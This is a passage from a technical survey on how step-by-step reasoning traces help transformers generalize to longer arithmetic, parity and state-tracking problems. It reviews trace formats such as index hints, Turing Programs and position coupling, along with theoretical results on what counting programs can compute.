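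$$\text{total risk} \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(Q_f),\, f(Q_g)\big)}_{\text{trajectory-mismatch risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(Q_g),\, g(Q_g)\big)}_{\text{oracle-trajectory risk}}$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality, with f(Q_g) as the intermediate point. Trajectory-mismatch risk is the error that comes from reaching a different final question because of the model's earlier mistakes. Oracle-trajectory risk is the model's error on the final question when all the earlier steps were correct. For 7 × 26, this second risk is the risk of getting 140 + 42 wrong.

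Oracle-trajectory risk is an ordinary error rate, except that the test questions may differ from the training questions. Learning theorists have long studied this situation as domain adaptation. Their results bound the risk by the sum of the error on the training questions, a measure of how much the two sets differ, and a term that doesn't depend on the model. A trace therefore helps when it turns hard questions into questions like those in training.

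There can still be many such questions. There are 810 products of a nonzero digit and a two-digit number, and the last step of this chain rule can require any of 640 different additions. A model that memorized every sum would need a table nearly as long as the table of products. The trace makes the problem easier only if the model can add pairs of numbers it hasn't seen together.

The trace also simplifies the list of a hundred numbers, since the last question is something like 4,950 + 50. But that addition is still outside the training data, so the oracle-trajectory risk may be high. If the task were to find only the last two digits of the sum, the model could drop the other digits at every step. The last question would then be something like 50 + 50, which is familiar.

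Oracle-trajectory risk covers only the final question, so it can miss most of the shift in a long trace. A model that failed on every total between 1,000 and 4,000 but added correctly above that would have no oracle-trajectory risk on this task, and all its errors would count as trajectory mismatch. The bound by Liang and colleagues is more useful for judging a whole trace because it adds up the gaps at all the steps. Zhang and colleagues also fix the number of questions and assume that the right chain rule is available, so their framework doesn't cover a model that chooses the wrong next step.

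### Starting from a later state

If accuracy drops late in a long problem, the states may have become unfamiliar, but the text has also become longer and the model has had more chances to make mistakes. Skipping the early steps and starting from the state they would have produced can isolate the effect of the states. Yang's dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), reports a 2023 test of this kind on the ChatGPT of that time.

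The problems have ten boxes and ten keys. Each step opens one box and takes one key, which changes two of twenty true-or-false facts. The prompt contains two or five steps with all twenty facts written out, followed by further steps without the facts. The model must then give all twenty facts as they stand after the last step, and an answer counts as correct only if all twenty are right. In half of the settings, random strings replace the ordinary names so the model can't rely on familiar words.

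| Names and worked steps in the prompt | From the beginning | Early steps skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names, two steps | 22% | 46% |
| Ordinary names, five steps | 36% | 60% |
| Random names, two steps | 19% | 48% |
| Random names, five steps | 52% | 54% |

Skipping steps to start from the more complex state helped a lot in three of the four settings and made almost no difference in the fourth. It wouldn't have helped if the complexity of the state were the whole problem, and Yang concludes that this complexity doesn't explain the decline. Each setting had only 50 problems, but differences of 24 points or more are hard to attribute to chance.

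The result is limited evidence about traces, because ChatGPT did not write any facts between the last worked step and its answer, so it had to combine several updates at once. Skipping steps also shortens the text and removes the chance of early errors, and the test can't separate those two causes. But the design is still useful for newer models. To test the running-total model on new values, one can give it a starting total of 4,950 and ten more numbers. If it makes as many mistakes as it did in the last ten steps of the long list, the large totals are probably the cause. To test it on a longer context alone, one can give it a hundred numbers between 1 and 9. The total then ends near 500, so the list is longer but all the values are familiar.

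*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) makes a similar distinction using an arithmetic card game. One harder version adds cards with values from 14 to 19, and another deals five cards. Models fine-tuned on answers alone got much worse as tasks required more planning or combined more operations. Training on traces consistently improved performance on the harder versions.

### Familiar operations in unfamiliar places

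In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) tested small transformers on sequences of operations that did not occur in training. Each training run used 100,000 examples, with sequences of two to six operations on strings of letters. Direct models learned to write only the final string, and step-by-step models learned to write the string after every operation.

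In one dataset, each of six operations replaces every letter with another according to its own random table. When the researchers split the sequences of operations randomly between training and test, step-by-step models were nearly perfect on the new sequences, while direct models got none right. Almost every test string was also new, since about 99.9% of the input strings were unique. This didn't hurt the step-by-step models, presumably because each table works letter by letter and the letters were familiar. Someone who measured coverage by counting known strings would have wrongly predicted failure.

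A random division also gives every operation about the same chance of appearing in each position, in training and in the test. Pruthi and colleagues then changed this. They use the term module coverage for how well the training data cover the positions and neighbours in which each operation appears at test time. For sequences of k operations, the shift in positions is

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{f} P_{\text{test}}(f\text{ at }j)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{test}}(f\text{ at }j)}{P_{\text{train}}(f\text{ at }j)}$$

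The sum is zero if the two distributions are the same. Suppose two operations each come first in half of the test sequences, but in training one comes first 90% of the time and the other 10%. The first position then contributes 0.51 to the sum over positions. If either operation never came first in training, the sum would be infinite. The researchers use a similar measure for pairs of neighbouring operations.

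At each position, the training data gave more weight to half of the operations, and the test data gave more weight to the other half. Changing the weights produced shifts of different sizes. At the strongest setting, a favoured operation had 220 times the weight of an unfavoured one. Accuracy fell steadily as the shift in positions grew, for both step-by-step and direct models. On the letter-replacement tasks, shifts in neighbouring pairs mattered only in the most extreme cases, where some pairs were missing from training.

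Strong weights can also reduce the variety of sequences. In a version that allowed repeats, the number of distinct sequences dropped from 360 to 50. Pruthi and colleagues therefore trained other models on equally few distinct sequences, but with balanced positions. Those models did better, so the shift itself was harmful.

They also varied the number of operations between training and test, padding every problem to seven positions with an operation that does nothing, which kept the text at a fixed length. Step-by-step models did well only when the number of real operations was close to the number in training. For models trained on six operations, the problems furthest from training had the fewest operations and would normally count as the easiest. Accuracy therefore depended more on how familiar the arrangement was than on how many steps the problem needed.

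### Steps practised only in isolation

A model may know a step without ever having used it inside a longer trace. Liang and colleagues tested this case by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on five operations such as reversing or rotating a string of symbols. The traces list the remaining operations and the current string at every step. In one experiment, the researchers removed one operation from all the longer training traces and kept it only in one-step examples. The models still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems, depending on which operation was removed. The lowest score was for an operation called Duplicate. If Duplicate makes strings longer, as its name suggests, then removing it from the longer traces also removed long strings, so the models faced unfamiliar strings as well as unfamiliar combinations of operations.

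These models had practised the other operations in traces of three and five steps. Models trained only on single steps solved just 22% of nine-step problems, which agrees with He and colleagues' finding that practice on single operations transfers poorly to whole sequences. A model seems to need some practice with complete traces, but not with every operation in them.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, asked what mixture of single facts and traces is best for training. In their artificial world, 64 objects and 8 relations give 512 facts, each stating which object a relation leads to from a given object. The facts are random, so a model can't infer one from the others. Every fact occurs in training as a single example, but some never occur inside a trace. On test chains that needed at least one fact missing from the traces, models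 trained on a mixture did better than models trained on either kind of data alone. The best share of single facts was generally larger for longer chains. The researchers' explanation is that long traces use up more of the training budget, which makes it more important to cover the facts with shorter examples.

Models do worse when some transitions are entirely missing from training. In *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), models reproduced withheld combinations of state and action less faithfully than familiar ones, and the gap remained when the number of states grew. Nine control models trained on all the combinations made no errors, so the task was learnable and the missing combinations caused the errors.

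### Why accuracy on easy instances doesn't reveal the gap

Developers usually test a model on new instances of the same kind as those in training. For the running-total model, these would be new lists of ten numbers. A model that has learned column addition and a model that has memorized sums up to 990 could both get them all right. If a model takes 3,000 randomly chosen steps without an error, one can be 95% confident that its error rate on steps of that kind is at most 0.1%. But even a larger test of this kind wouldn't show how well the model handles additions above 990, because it wouldn't contain any.

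A model's weakness can be hard to notice even when it affects some easy instances. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of step, and 1% of all steps are of that kind. About 3% of three-step problems contain such a step, but about 63% of hundred-step problems do.

The experiments by Liang and colleagues show how far performance on short problems can mislead. The predictions below assume that the risk of error per step on nine-step problems is the same as on three-step problems:

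| Training traces | Three steps | Nine steps, predicted | Nine steps, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 91.8% | 77% | 22.3% |
| Three steps | 99.3% | 98% | 79.3% |
| Three and five steps | 100% | 100% | 90.4% |

The models trained on three-step traces made almost no mistakes on three-step problems but failed on one in five nine-step problems. A constant error rate per step can't explain this. Self-conditioning, the tendency to make more errors after earlier ones, can't explain much of it either, because a single error normally spoils the answer anyway. The steps themselves must have become less reliable. One likely reason is that the list of remaining operations was longer than any the models saw in training.

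Test problems that look new can also be equivalent to ones seen in training. For example, sorting a string and then picking its most frequent letter gives the same result as picking that letter directly. Pruthi and colleagues found that direct models got only 4% of new sequences right when none had an equivalent in training, but 70% when all did. Some step-by-step models gave correct final answers after incorrect intermediate strings, so grading only the answers would have missed these errors.

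A model may also learn a separate method for each length. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) measures how much models share one mechanism across lengths, and finds that the models that share a lot are also the ones that handle longer instances. A model without this sharing can still be accurate at every length in its training data.

### Checking coverage before using a model on harder instances

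For running totals or the S5 task, a short program can produce the correct states for hard instances and calculate what share of those states, or of the pairs of state and next input, occurred in training. *Internalized Experience* (2026) defines this kind of coverage separately for each step of a trace. It increases coverage by applying a fixed set of actions to more objects and states, without changing the length of the traces.

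The hard tasks that people most want help with have no such program, so the only available states are the ones the model writes. These can still be informative. Every step up to the first unfamiliar state has familiar inputs, so the trace is probably correct to that point, and the unfamiliar state is probably one that the problem really produces. People should stop relying on tests from easier instances there. Later states are less informative because the model may already have made a mistake.

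It is hard to decide what counts as familiar. The total 4,482 is new as a number, but its digits are not, and in the letter-replacement experiment nearly all the strings were new yet caused no trouble. A current language model has also certainly seen additions with four-digit numbers in pretraining, even if its fine-tuning data contain none, and outsiders usually can't search the pretraining data to check. Measuring coverage on the fine-tuning data alone would therefore wrongly classify many states as unfamiliar.

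Testing the step on chosen states is more direct. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) gave models a correct trace up to a random point, inserted a state from a different problem, and checked whether the model simplified it correctly. Models that frequently wrote states derived each state from the one before, but models stopped doing so when the gaps between written states were long.

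The same method could test a model on states from hard instances by putting them into short traces. Someone who can't label a whole hard instance can often label a single step, such as 4,950 + 50, so this check needs far less supervision than grading complete solutions. The labelled steps could also be added to the training data to close part of the gap. But the tester has to know roughly which states hard instances will produce, and a short trace doesn't reproduce the long context in which they will appear. For example, a model trained to compute parity could pass this check on both of its states and still fail on a long string.

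## Trace formats that keep each step the same at any length

In Anil and colleagues' experiments, masks that pointed to the right bit at every step helped models with longer parity strings. From 2023 on, several groups instead changed how they wrote the problem and the trace so that the model could find the relevant tokens itself. Their formats look very different, but all follow the principle that each new token should depend on only a few earlier tokens, which the model should be able to find the same way whether the problem has 5 digits or 50.

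### Adding 54 and 37 in two formats

In the plain format, the model reads 54+37= and writes 91. To write the 9, it needs the 5 and the 3, which are the first and fourth tokens. Matching digits are 11 tokens apart when the numbers have ten digits and 21 apart when they have twenty, so the model has to look in different places as the numbers get longer. The first digit of the answer can also depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, 499 + 500 starts with a 9, but 499 + 501 starts with a 1.

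Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, fixed both problems. (This is a different group from the one behind least-to-most prompting.) They put a letter called an index hint before each digit, with the same letter for digits of the same place value, and had the model write the answer from right to left. The whole sequence becomes a5b4+a3b7>b1a9. Leaving out the zeros that pad the numbers, the model writes it like this:

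| Token written | What the model needs | Where it finds it |
|---|---|---|
| b | The last hint in the question | Two places before the > |
| 1 | 4 and 7 | After each b in the question |
| a | The hint that precedes b | One step back in the order of hints |
| 9 | 5 and 3, and the carry | After each a, and from the step before |

The trace doesn't contain the carry, but the model can compute it from the previous step. There is a carry if the previous two digits added up to more than 9, or if they added up to exactly 9 and the model wrote a 0, which means a carry had come in from further right. This rule works for numbers of any length.

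In the plain format, models did no better than chance on numbers five or more digits longer than those in training. With hints and reversed answers, most models trained on numbers of a little over 40 digits were perfect on 50-digit sums, including those with the longest possible chain of carries. With hints but answers in the normal order, models did well on random sums but failed on those with long chains of carries. Random sums rarely carry far, so models can do well on them without learning long carries. When the researchers trained models on sums with carry chains of all lengths equally often, the normal order worked too.

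### Which tasks have a short program

Zhou and colleagues explain these results with RASP, a programming language for computations that transformers can perform. RASP programs have no loops, and each line translates into at most one layer. Their version, RASP-L, also forbids operations that might need different weights at different lengths. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move from one to the next, but it cannot find the middle of the question by halving a position, and plain addition would require that step.

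*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization* conjectures that a transformer trained on short instances will probably handle longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The conjecture also requires training data varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on longer inputs.

Some tasks meet these conditions without a trace. Sorting takes one line, which finds the smallest number in the list that is larger than the last one written. Models could sort lists of 50 numbers if the longest lists they trained on had at least 35. Copying a sequence is easy when every symbol is different, because the model can find the last symbol it wrote in the original sequence and copy the one after it. When there are only two symbols, this lookup finds many matches, and models failed on longer sequences.

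Parity has no short RASP-L program, but each step of a suitable trace does. For the string a0b0c1d1e0, the trace is + c - d +, where + means even and - means odd. At each step, the model finds the next letter that comes before a 1, copies it, and flips the sign. The researchers trained 20 models for each maximum training length. Some of the models trained on up to 30 bits were perfect on 50 bits, as were all of those trained on up to 40. Models trained on a shorter trace, which gave only the last digit of the count of ones and then the answer, had no significant success on longer strings, because they still had to do all the counting in one pass.

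A trace can also hurt performance. In one task, the model has to name the most frequent symbol in a sequence. Attention can count the matches for every symbol in parallel, so a short program solves the task in one pass, and models without a trace did well on much longer sequences. Models with a trace learned more slowly and gave fewer correct final answers on long sequences. The researchers then simplified the trace by listing the symbols in order of appearance, so that the model didn't have to sort them, but it still did much worse than models without a trace. Writing out more steps therefore helps only if the steps are easier for a transformer than the original task, which people can't judge by how easy the steps look to them.

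The conjecture has limits as a predictor of success. There is no practical method for finding the shortest RASP-L program for a task, so failing to find a short one doesn't prove that none exists. The conjecture also doesn't predict how far beyond its training length a model will succeed. Results on several tasks, including addition and parity, were worse with rotary positional encoding, which many current language models use.

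### Hiding everything but the latest state

In the parity trace with hints, the model needs only the latest sign and hint, but it can still see all the earlier ones. Abbe and colleagues remove them. In their inductive scratchpad, the model computes each state from the question Q and the previous state alone:

$$s[k] = g(Q,\, s[k-1])$$

A mask hides the older states, and the positions are renumbered so that every state appears to come directly after the question. The fiftieth step then looks the same as the second except for the state's content. This is the format that succeeded on the longer paths in the ring task.

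For parity, the researchers scattered the bits at random over 60 places, numbered from 0. Each state contains a bit's place, its value and the parity so far. If the input starts with _01_1, the first three states are [1]0,0 then [2]1,1 then [4]1,0. Models trained on up to 30 bits did well on 50, but at 55 bits success depended on the random seed, which sets the initial weights among other things.

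Their most successful format for addition moves the digits so that the model never has to search for them. Random letters come before each number, so 46 + 98 might start as fs/46+ih/98, with a slash where each number begins. The model adds the last digits, 6 and 8, writes 4 and carries 1. It then moves both digits to the front, which gives 6fs/4 and 8ih/9, and again adds the last digits. After one more move, both slashes are at the end, so the model writes the final carry and stops with 144. With this format, models trained on numbers of up to four digits could add numbers of up to 26 digits, and a few reached 30. A format with blank spaces between the digits looks more natural but extended only from 10 digits to 18 or 20.

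Results varied between random seeds, so the researchers ran each of these experiments ten times and reported the median. The results were also sensitive to dropout and weight decay, two common ways to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely.

The random letters also keep the text at a fixed width, so a four-digit number takes as much space as a 26-digit one. The model has therefore seen every position in a long test problem during training. This removes one source of the step-level distribution shift, but it requires choosing the maximum length before training.

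### Copying the problem with small changes

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, wanted a format for any algorithm. In a Turing machine, each step leaves the tape unchanged except near the head. A Turing Program therefore writes out the whole tape at every step, copying the previous line with a few small changes. For 4324 + 139, the trace is:

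| Line | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 4324+139 | The question |
| 432e+13j (1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1 |
| 43c+1d (0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| 4d+b (0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| e+^ (0,4463) | 4 plus nothing is 4 |
| 4463 | The answer |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the two digits in use, which the next line drops. The brackets contain the carry and the answer so far. Nye and colleagues' addition traces also dropped used digits, but Hou and colleagues combined theirs with a positional encoding that makes copying reliable. With this encoding, some attention heads can attend only to the last few tokens, while the others can attend to all tokens but get no position information.

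Their 150-million-parameter model, trained on numbers of up to 50 digits, added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. It could read only the latest 500 tokens. A trace for 100-digit numbers contains about 15,000 digits, so the model soon could no longer read the question, but it could still read the previous line. It succeeded because each line contains all the information required to write the next one.

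The same method worked for multiplying a long number by a one-digit or three-digit number, and for fitting a straight line to data by gradient descent, where length means the number of data points. To test the claim that the format suits any algorithm, the researchers generated ten random Turing machines and trained a model on each. The models predicted single steps almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as those in training. But they did not have to run the machines for many steps, so this test provides little evidence about complete traces.

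Copying can fail when the text repeats itself. The researchers prove that a RASP program can run Turing Programs for very long inputs if no sequence of n tokens, for a fixed number n, occurs twice in the text. The program keeps its place by matching the last n tokens it wrote with the previous line. In a number with a hundred 3s in a row, this match fails because every place in the row looks the same. The addition tests used random digits, so long repeats would have been very rare, and the 98% may not hold for numbers with less variety.

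### Giving matching tokens the same position

Position coupling changes the position numbers that the model receives, but not the text, so that tokens that belong together get the same number. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the parity format from Anil and colleagues' experiments. The string 0101 and its trace are written as 0101=0110, with the position numbers 234512345. To write the third state, the model uses the previous state and the bit with the same position number as the third state.

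Models with this numbering were nearly perfect on strings of up to 100 bits. With the same trace but other positional encodings, models did well only up to about 35 bits, and without a trace their accuracy soon fell to chance. The difference between encodings is good evidence for the earlier diagnosis that distractors make the next bit hard to find, since only the signal for finding that bit changed. The comparison with Anil and colleagues' results is less direct because they fine-tuned much larger pretrained models.

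Cho and colleagues then extended addition to both longer numbers and more of them. The trace contains the running totals with their digits reversed, so 57 + 48 + 96 becomes 057+048+096=000>750>501>102. Every token has two position numbers, one for its place value and one for where its number comes in the list. Training problems had up to ten numbers of up to ten digits. A model with two layers and two attention heads per layer got at least 90% of problems right at every size up to thirty numbers of thirty digits. The largest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so the error rate per token was about 0.01%. Models that used the same trace with other positional encodings already failed on thirteen numbers of thirteen digits.

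In a trained one-layer model, each attention head mostly attended to no more than two earlier tokens, one in the question and one in the trace. A model adding eleven numbers without writing a trace attended to eleven positions for every digit.

The researchers start the position numbers at a random point in each training example, so the model also trains on high numbers. As with the fixed-width format, the highest number they allow limits the length of problem the model can handle.

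The main results for all these formats were:

| Format | Task | Largest training size | Test size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints | Addition with longest carries | Just over 40 digits | 50 digits | Most runs perfect |
| Index hints | Parity | 30 bits | 50 bits | Some runs perfect |
| Index hints | Parity | 40 bits | 50 bits | All runs perfect |
| Inductive scratchpad | Parity | 30 bits | 50 bits | Good, less reliable at 55 |
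| Inductive scratchpad, moving digits | Addition | 4 digits | 26 digits | Median run succeeds |
| Turing Program | Addition | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Turing Program | Multiplication by three digits | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Turing Program | Gradient descent | 50 data points | 80 data points | 95% |
| Position coupling, two layers | Adding many numbers | 10 numbers of 10 digits | 30 numbers of 30 digits | At least 90% |
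| Position coupling | Multiplication | 10 × 10 digits | 20 × 15 digits | At least 78% |

These figures don't rank the formats, because the groups used different models, amounts of training and definitions of success.

### Conditions on a format

Two theories from 2025 try to define in general which formats extend to longer problems. In one, presented at the ICLR conference, Xiao and Liu call their condition (n, r)-consistency. Roughly, a format meets the condition if n windows of text, each r tokens wide, always determine the next step, and the same windows lead to the same step in problems of every length.

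The plain parity trace does not meet this condition. Take a string of 41 ones followed by a zero and more ones. After three bits the trace reads 101, and after 41 bits it also ends in 101. The next state is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but short windows at the end of the trace look the same in both, and nothing in them tells the model which bit is next. If every bit and every state has a hint, the string 1101 becomes a1b1c0d1 and its trace a1b0c0d1. To write the last state, the model needs only c0d at the end of its trace and d1 in the question. Two windows of three tokens are therefore enough at any length, provided there are enough different hints. (Kraus and colleagues study similar markers, which they call signpost tokens.)

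Golowich and colleagues propose a sparsity condition, under which each new token depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens. They prove that an idealized transformer can then handle longer sequences than those it was trained on. Parity without a trace fails this condition because the answer depends on every bit, but a parity trace meets it because each state depends on only two tokens. Sparsity also makes each step easier to learn by keeping it below the globality barrier.

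But sparsity isn't sufficient, because the plain parity trace is sparse and still fails on long strings with most positional encodings. A real model must also be able to find the few tokens it needs, and the theory of Golowich and colleagues helps explain why position coupling solves this problem. Sparsity isn't necessary either, since models found the most frequent symbol in longer sequences without writing a trace, even though the answer depends on every symbol.

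Whether a task looks sparse also depends on how people write it down. A March 2026 paper on integer multiplication argues that the task's long-range dependency comes from its layout. On a single line, the last digits of two numbers move further apart as the numbers grow. In a grid with one number along the top and the other down the side, each pair of digits meets in one cell, and a carry only has to move to a neighbouring cell. Cho and colleagues get a similar effect on a single line by giving each token three position numbers. Even with a better layout, a carry may have to pass through many cells one after another, so the task still requires a sequence of steps.

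### What the designer already knows

People who already knew the algorithm designed all these formats. To write a Turing Program for addition, a person has to know that the carry moves left and that used digits no longer matter. Someone who knows this can also write a few lines of code that add numbers without errors, and so doesn't need the model. Cho and colleagues concede that their method works only for tasks with a well-defined structure, and that even then the design relies heavily on intuition. Hou and colleagues say that their own traces can be very long and cumbersome, and may not be useful in real applications.

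The results still count against the view of Dziri and colleagues that transformers only match pieces of familiar problems. A two-layer model that writes a thousand correct tokens for a problem far larger than any in training must have learned something close to a general rule. The results also show that the format caused at least some earlier failures. But they don't show that a model would find a good format by itself, and Frydenlund's models didn't when he let them choose the order of the trace. The models in all four studies were small and trained from scratch on one task at a time, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to large pretrained models.

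Some methods need less from the designer than others. Index hints require the designer to know only which tokens belong together, while the format with moving digits depends on the order in which addition uses the digits. Golowich and colleagues train a model to predict the position numbers, which makes coupling possible for more tasks, though the training examples must still contain the right numbers. Abbe and colleagues suggest that a model pretrained on many inductive tasks might start to use the inductive format on new ones, but they leave this to future work.

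For supervision, the objection matters most when nobody knows what the state should contain. People who can label every step of a short calculation already know its step function and can probably design a reasonable format for it. They might then rely on the model for calculations too long to check by hand. But in a research project, people often can't tell which early findings will matter later, so they can't specify in advance what each step should copy forward.

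## Proofs about traces longer than those in training

The theorems about what a trace adds to a transformer allow any setting of the weights, including settings that no training would find. The experiments with trace formats use trained weights, but cover only a few tasks and a limited range of lengths. Several theorists have since included training in the theory by asking which problems a transformer can solve with a trace if it learns the trace from short instances and then has to continue it correctly on much longer ones.

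Kraus and colleagues find no gain beyond TC0 with a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings, while Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent can teach a transformer to solve an NC1-complete problem with traces longer than those in training. These results seem to conflict mostly because the two groups make different assumptions about the vocabulary.

### Programs that only count

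Kraus and colleagues state their results in terms of C-RASP (Counting RASP), a relative of the RASP-L language from the work on index hints. A C-RASP program can check which token is at a position, count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add and compare such counts, and combine conditions with AND, OR and NOT. The version for standard positional encodings can also read the token a fixed number of positions back. A program that writes a trace has one condition for each token in the vocabulary, and at every step it writes the token whose condition is true.

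A C-RASP program can compute parity only if it writes the right kind of trace. The program starts with E (even), then alternates between O (odd) and E until it has written one more letter than there are ones in the input. For 1101, which has three ones, it writes E O E O, and the last letter gives the answer, odd. At each step, the program makes two counts and checks the previous letter. The usual trace, which records one state per bit, isn't allowed in C-RASP because the model has to find the next unread bit in the input.

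*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) connects these programs to learning through an idealized learner. This learner receives every instance up to some length, with the correct outputs, and chooses the simplest transformer that reproduces them all. The measure of simplicity favours small models and rules that work the same way everywhere in the text. A model that switches to another rule after length 30 is more complicated than one with a single rule, so the learner chooses the single rule. If a C-RASP program can do the task, then once the training length is large enough, the chosen transformer is also correct on longer instances. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extends this guarantee to traces.

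### The barrier for a fixed vocabulary

Kraus and colleagues prove that if a C-RASP program can write a trace that solves a yes-or-no problem, then the problem is in TC0, no matter how long the trace is.

The proof imagines two people, Alice, who has the input, and Bob, who has to write the trace. Bob's program can only count, so he only needs Alice to send him the values of its counts at the end of the input. The number of counts is fixed, and none of them can exceed the length N of the input, so Alice's message takes a number of bits proportional to log N. There are therefore only polynomially many possible messages. A circuit can compute the message with majority gates and look up the answer that Bob's trace would reach in a built-in table. Because the table already contains the answer, it doesn't matter how many steps Bob would have taken.

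A message made up of ten counts over a 100-bit string leaves out most of the input. The counts can take at most about 1.1 × 10²⁰ combinations of values, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings, so fewer than one string in ten billion can have a combination that no other string shares. A longer trace can't recover the missing information.

Jiang and colleagues had already used a similar argument to show that C-RASP traces cannot recognize palindromes, which are strings that read the same in both directions. A constant-depth circuit can recognize them by comparing the first letter with the last, the second with the second last, and so on, so C-RASP traces can't even solve every problem in TC0. The palindrome argument doesn't apply to the S5 task, because a machine with 120 states can solve it at any length. The theorem by Kraus and colleagues does apply to that task if TC0 and NC1 differ.

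They show that for a problem outside TC0, the test length can be increased along with the training length in a way that makes the idealized learner fail again and again. The result covers models with absolute positional encodings or none, and they expect the same failure with rotary encodings. But the failures may occur only at lengths far beyond those in training, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model trained on 30 steps handling 60.

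### Copying and finding the latest value

In Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine, the model reads the tape by searching the trace for the last time the head was in the same place. Kraus and colleagues identify two operations in such simulations that don't extend reliably to longer texts.

One is copying arbitrary strings, where a model can lose its place if the text repeats itself, as with Turing Programs. The other is last-occurrence retrieval, which means finding the latest of several values that the trace records for the same item. For example, a tape cell now contains 1 if the trace records the values 1, 0, 1 for it in that order, and 0 if the trace records 1, 1, 0. Both records have two 1s and one 0, so a program that only counts them can't determine the cell's current value.

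Signpost tokens deal with copying. Each cell has its own signpost, which appears next to the cell's content in the input and again in the trace whenever the head is at that cell. Signposts generalize index hints, and the theory helps explain why index hints work.

A value-change trace removes the need for last-occurrence retrieval. It records a cell's old and new values, and only when they differ. If a cell starts at 0, the values 1, 0, 1 are recorded as 0→1, 1→0, 0→1, and the values 1, 1, 0 as 0→1, 1→0. The cell contains 1 if it has changed to 1 once more than it has changed back, so counting the changes in each direction is enough to find its current value, whatever their order.

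A longer tape needs more signposts, so the vocabulary has to grow with the problem. An extension called C\*-RASP allows this and adds an operation that checks whether two signposts are the same or a fixed distance apart in the sequence of signposts, so a program doesn't need a separate rule for each signpost. As in position coupling, the numbering starts at a random point in each training example.

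Kraus and colleagues prove that a C\*-RASP trace can simulate any Turing machine, and that an idealized learner with a growing vocabulary learns to continue the trace to longer lengths. The simulation is efficient because the length of the trace is at most proportional to the machine's running time plus the length of the input.

### One simulated step

For a machine with a single tape, each step takes four tokens: the machine's state, the signpost of the cell under the head, a separator, and the change to that cell. Suppose the machine is in state A at cell c7. This cell contained 0 in the input, and the trace so far records the changes 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1 for it. When the machine reads 1 in state A, its rule is to write 0, switch to state B and move right. The trace has just reached "A c7 #", where # is the separator, and continues as follows:

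| Token written | How the model finds it |
|---|---|
| 1→0 | The cell started with 0, changed to 1 twice and changed back once, so it contains 1, and the rule for A and 1 is to write 0 |
| B | The same rule gives the new state |
| c8 | The head moves right, to the signpost after c7 |
| # | Every fourth token is the separator |

The model counts the changes by finding earlier entries that have c7 two places before them, and it does this the same way at step 10 and step 10,000. The later step may still be harder for a real model. If a cell has changed from 0 to 1 5,001 times and back 5,000 times, the model has to detect a difference of one between two large counts, which is trivial for a C\*-RASP program but not for an attention layer that uses rounded numbers.

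### Tests of signposts and value-change traces

Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters from scratch on instances of length up to 30 and tested them up to length 60. In the value-change trace for parity, the model wrote a new state only when it read a 1. For Boolean evaluation, the model computed the value of a nested formula such as (NOT true) AND false. A formula's length is the number of operators and truth values in it. For the S5 task, the model tracked five objects through a series of swaps.

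| Task | Trace format | Result on longer instances |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | State after every bit | Fails |
| Parity | Value changes | Works up to twice the trained length |
| Boolean evaluation | Plain | Much worse than with signposts |
| Boolean evaluation | Signposts | Marked improvement |
| S5 | Plain | Much worse than with signposts |
| S5 | Signposts | Works up to about 1.7 times the trained length |
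| S5 | Signposts and value changes | Best of the three |

An additional task, with only two kinds of object in the five places, shows the effect of each device more directly. Models often copied the wrong swap from the input without signposts, and did so much less often with them. On long instances, most of the remaining errors were wrong updates of the state. These update errors stayed rare when the trace also recorded value changes. This is good evidence that the two obstacles from the theory also cause errors in real training.

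The overall scores are weaker evidence. The researchers ran seven random seeds for each format and reported the best three, chosen on a validation set that included instances longer than those in training. Someone who has labels only for short instances couldn't choose models this way. In Boolean evaluation, the signposts also numbered the parts of the formula in the order of evaluation, and each operator came with the numbers of the parts it needed, so the model didn't have to work out the structure of the brackets. When the training length was 50, only one run on the S5 task generalized to longer instances. Kraus and colleagues suspect these models needed more training.

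They also tried the two devices as prompts for three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B. With five worked examples in the prompt and ordinary numbers as signposts, accuracy on Boolean evaluation and the S5 task generally improved, especially on longer instances. Without signposts, the models sometimes did worse than random guessing because they stopped following the instructions.

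In another test, the models read a short program that repeatedly assigned new values to variables, and had to give the final values without first writing a trace. All three did much better when comments such as "node_b: 1 -> 0" stood next to the lines that changed a value. This suggests that recording value changes helps outside Turing machines too. However, the comments also repeat each new value and draw attention to the variables that changed, and the test doesn't separate these effects from the counting described in the theory.

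### Gradient descent on state tracking

Huang and colleagues study gradient descent itself, but on a much simpler model, a single layer without positional encoding. Their problems consist of short clauses that link named variables. Take a dial with six positions, numbered 0 to 5, and these clauses:

- x₁ = x₀ + 4
- x₂ = x₁ + 3
- x₀ = 2

The trace adds x₁ = 0 and then x₂ = 3, since the dial goes back to 0 after 5. The names in each problem come at random from a long list, and no two variables in the same problem share a name.

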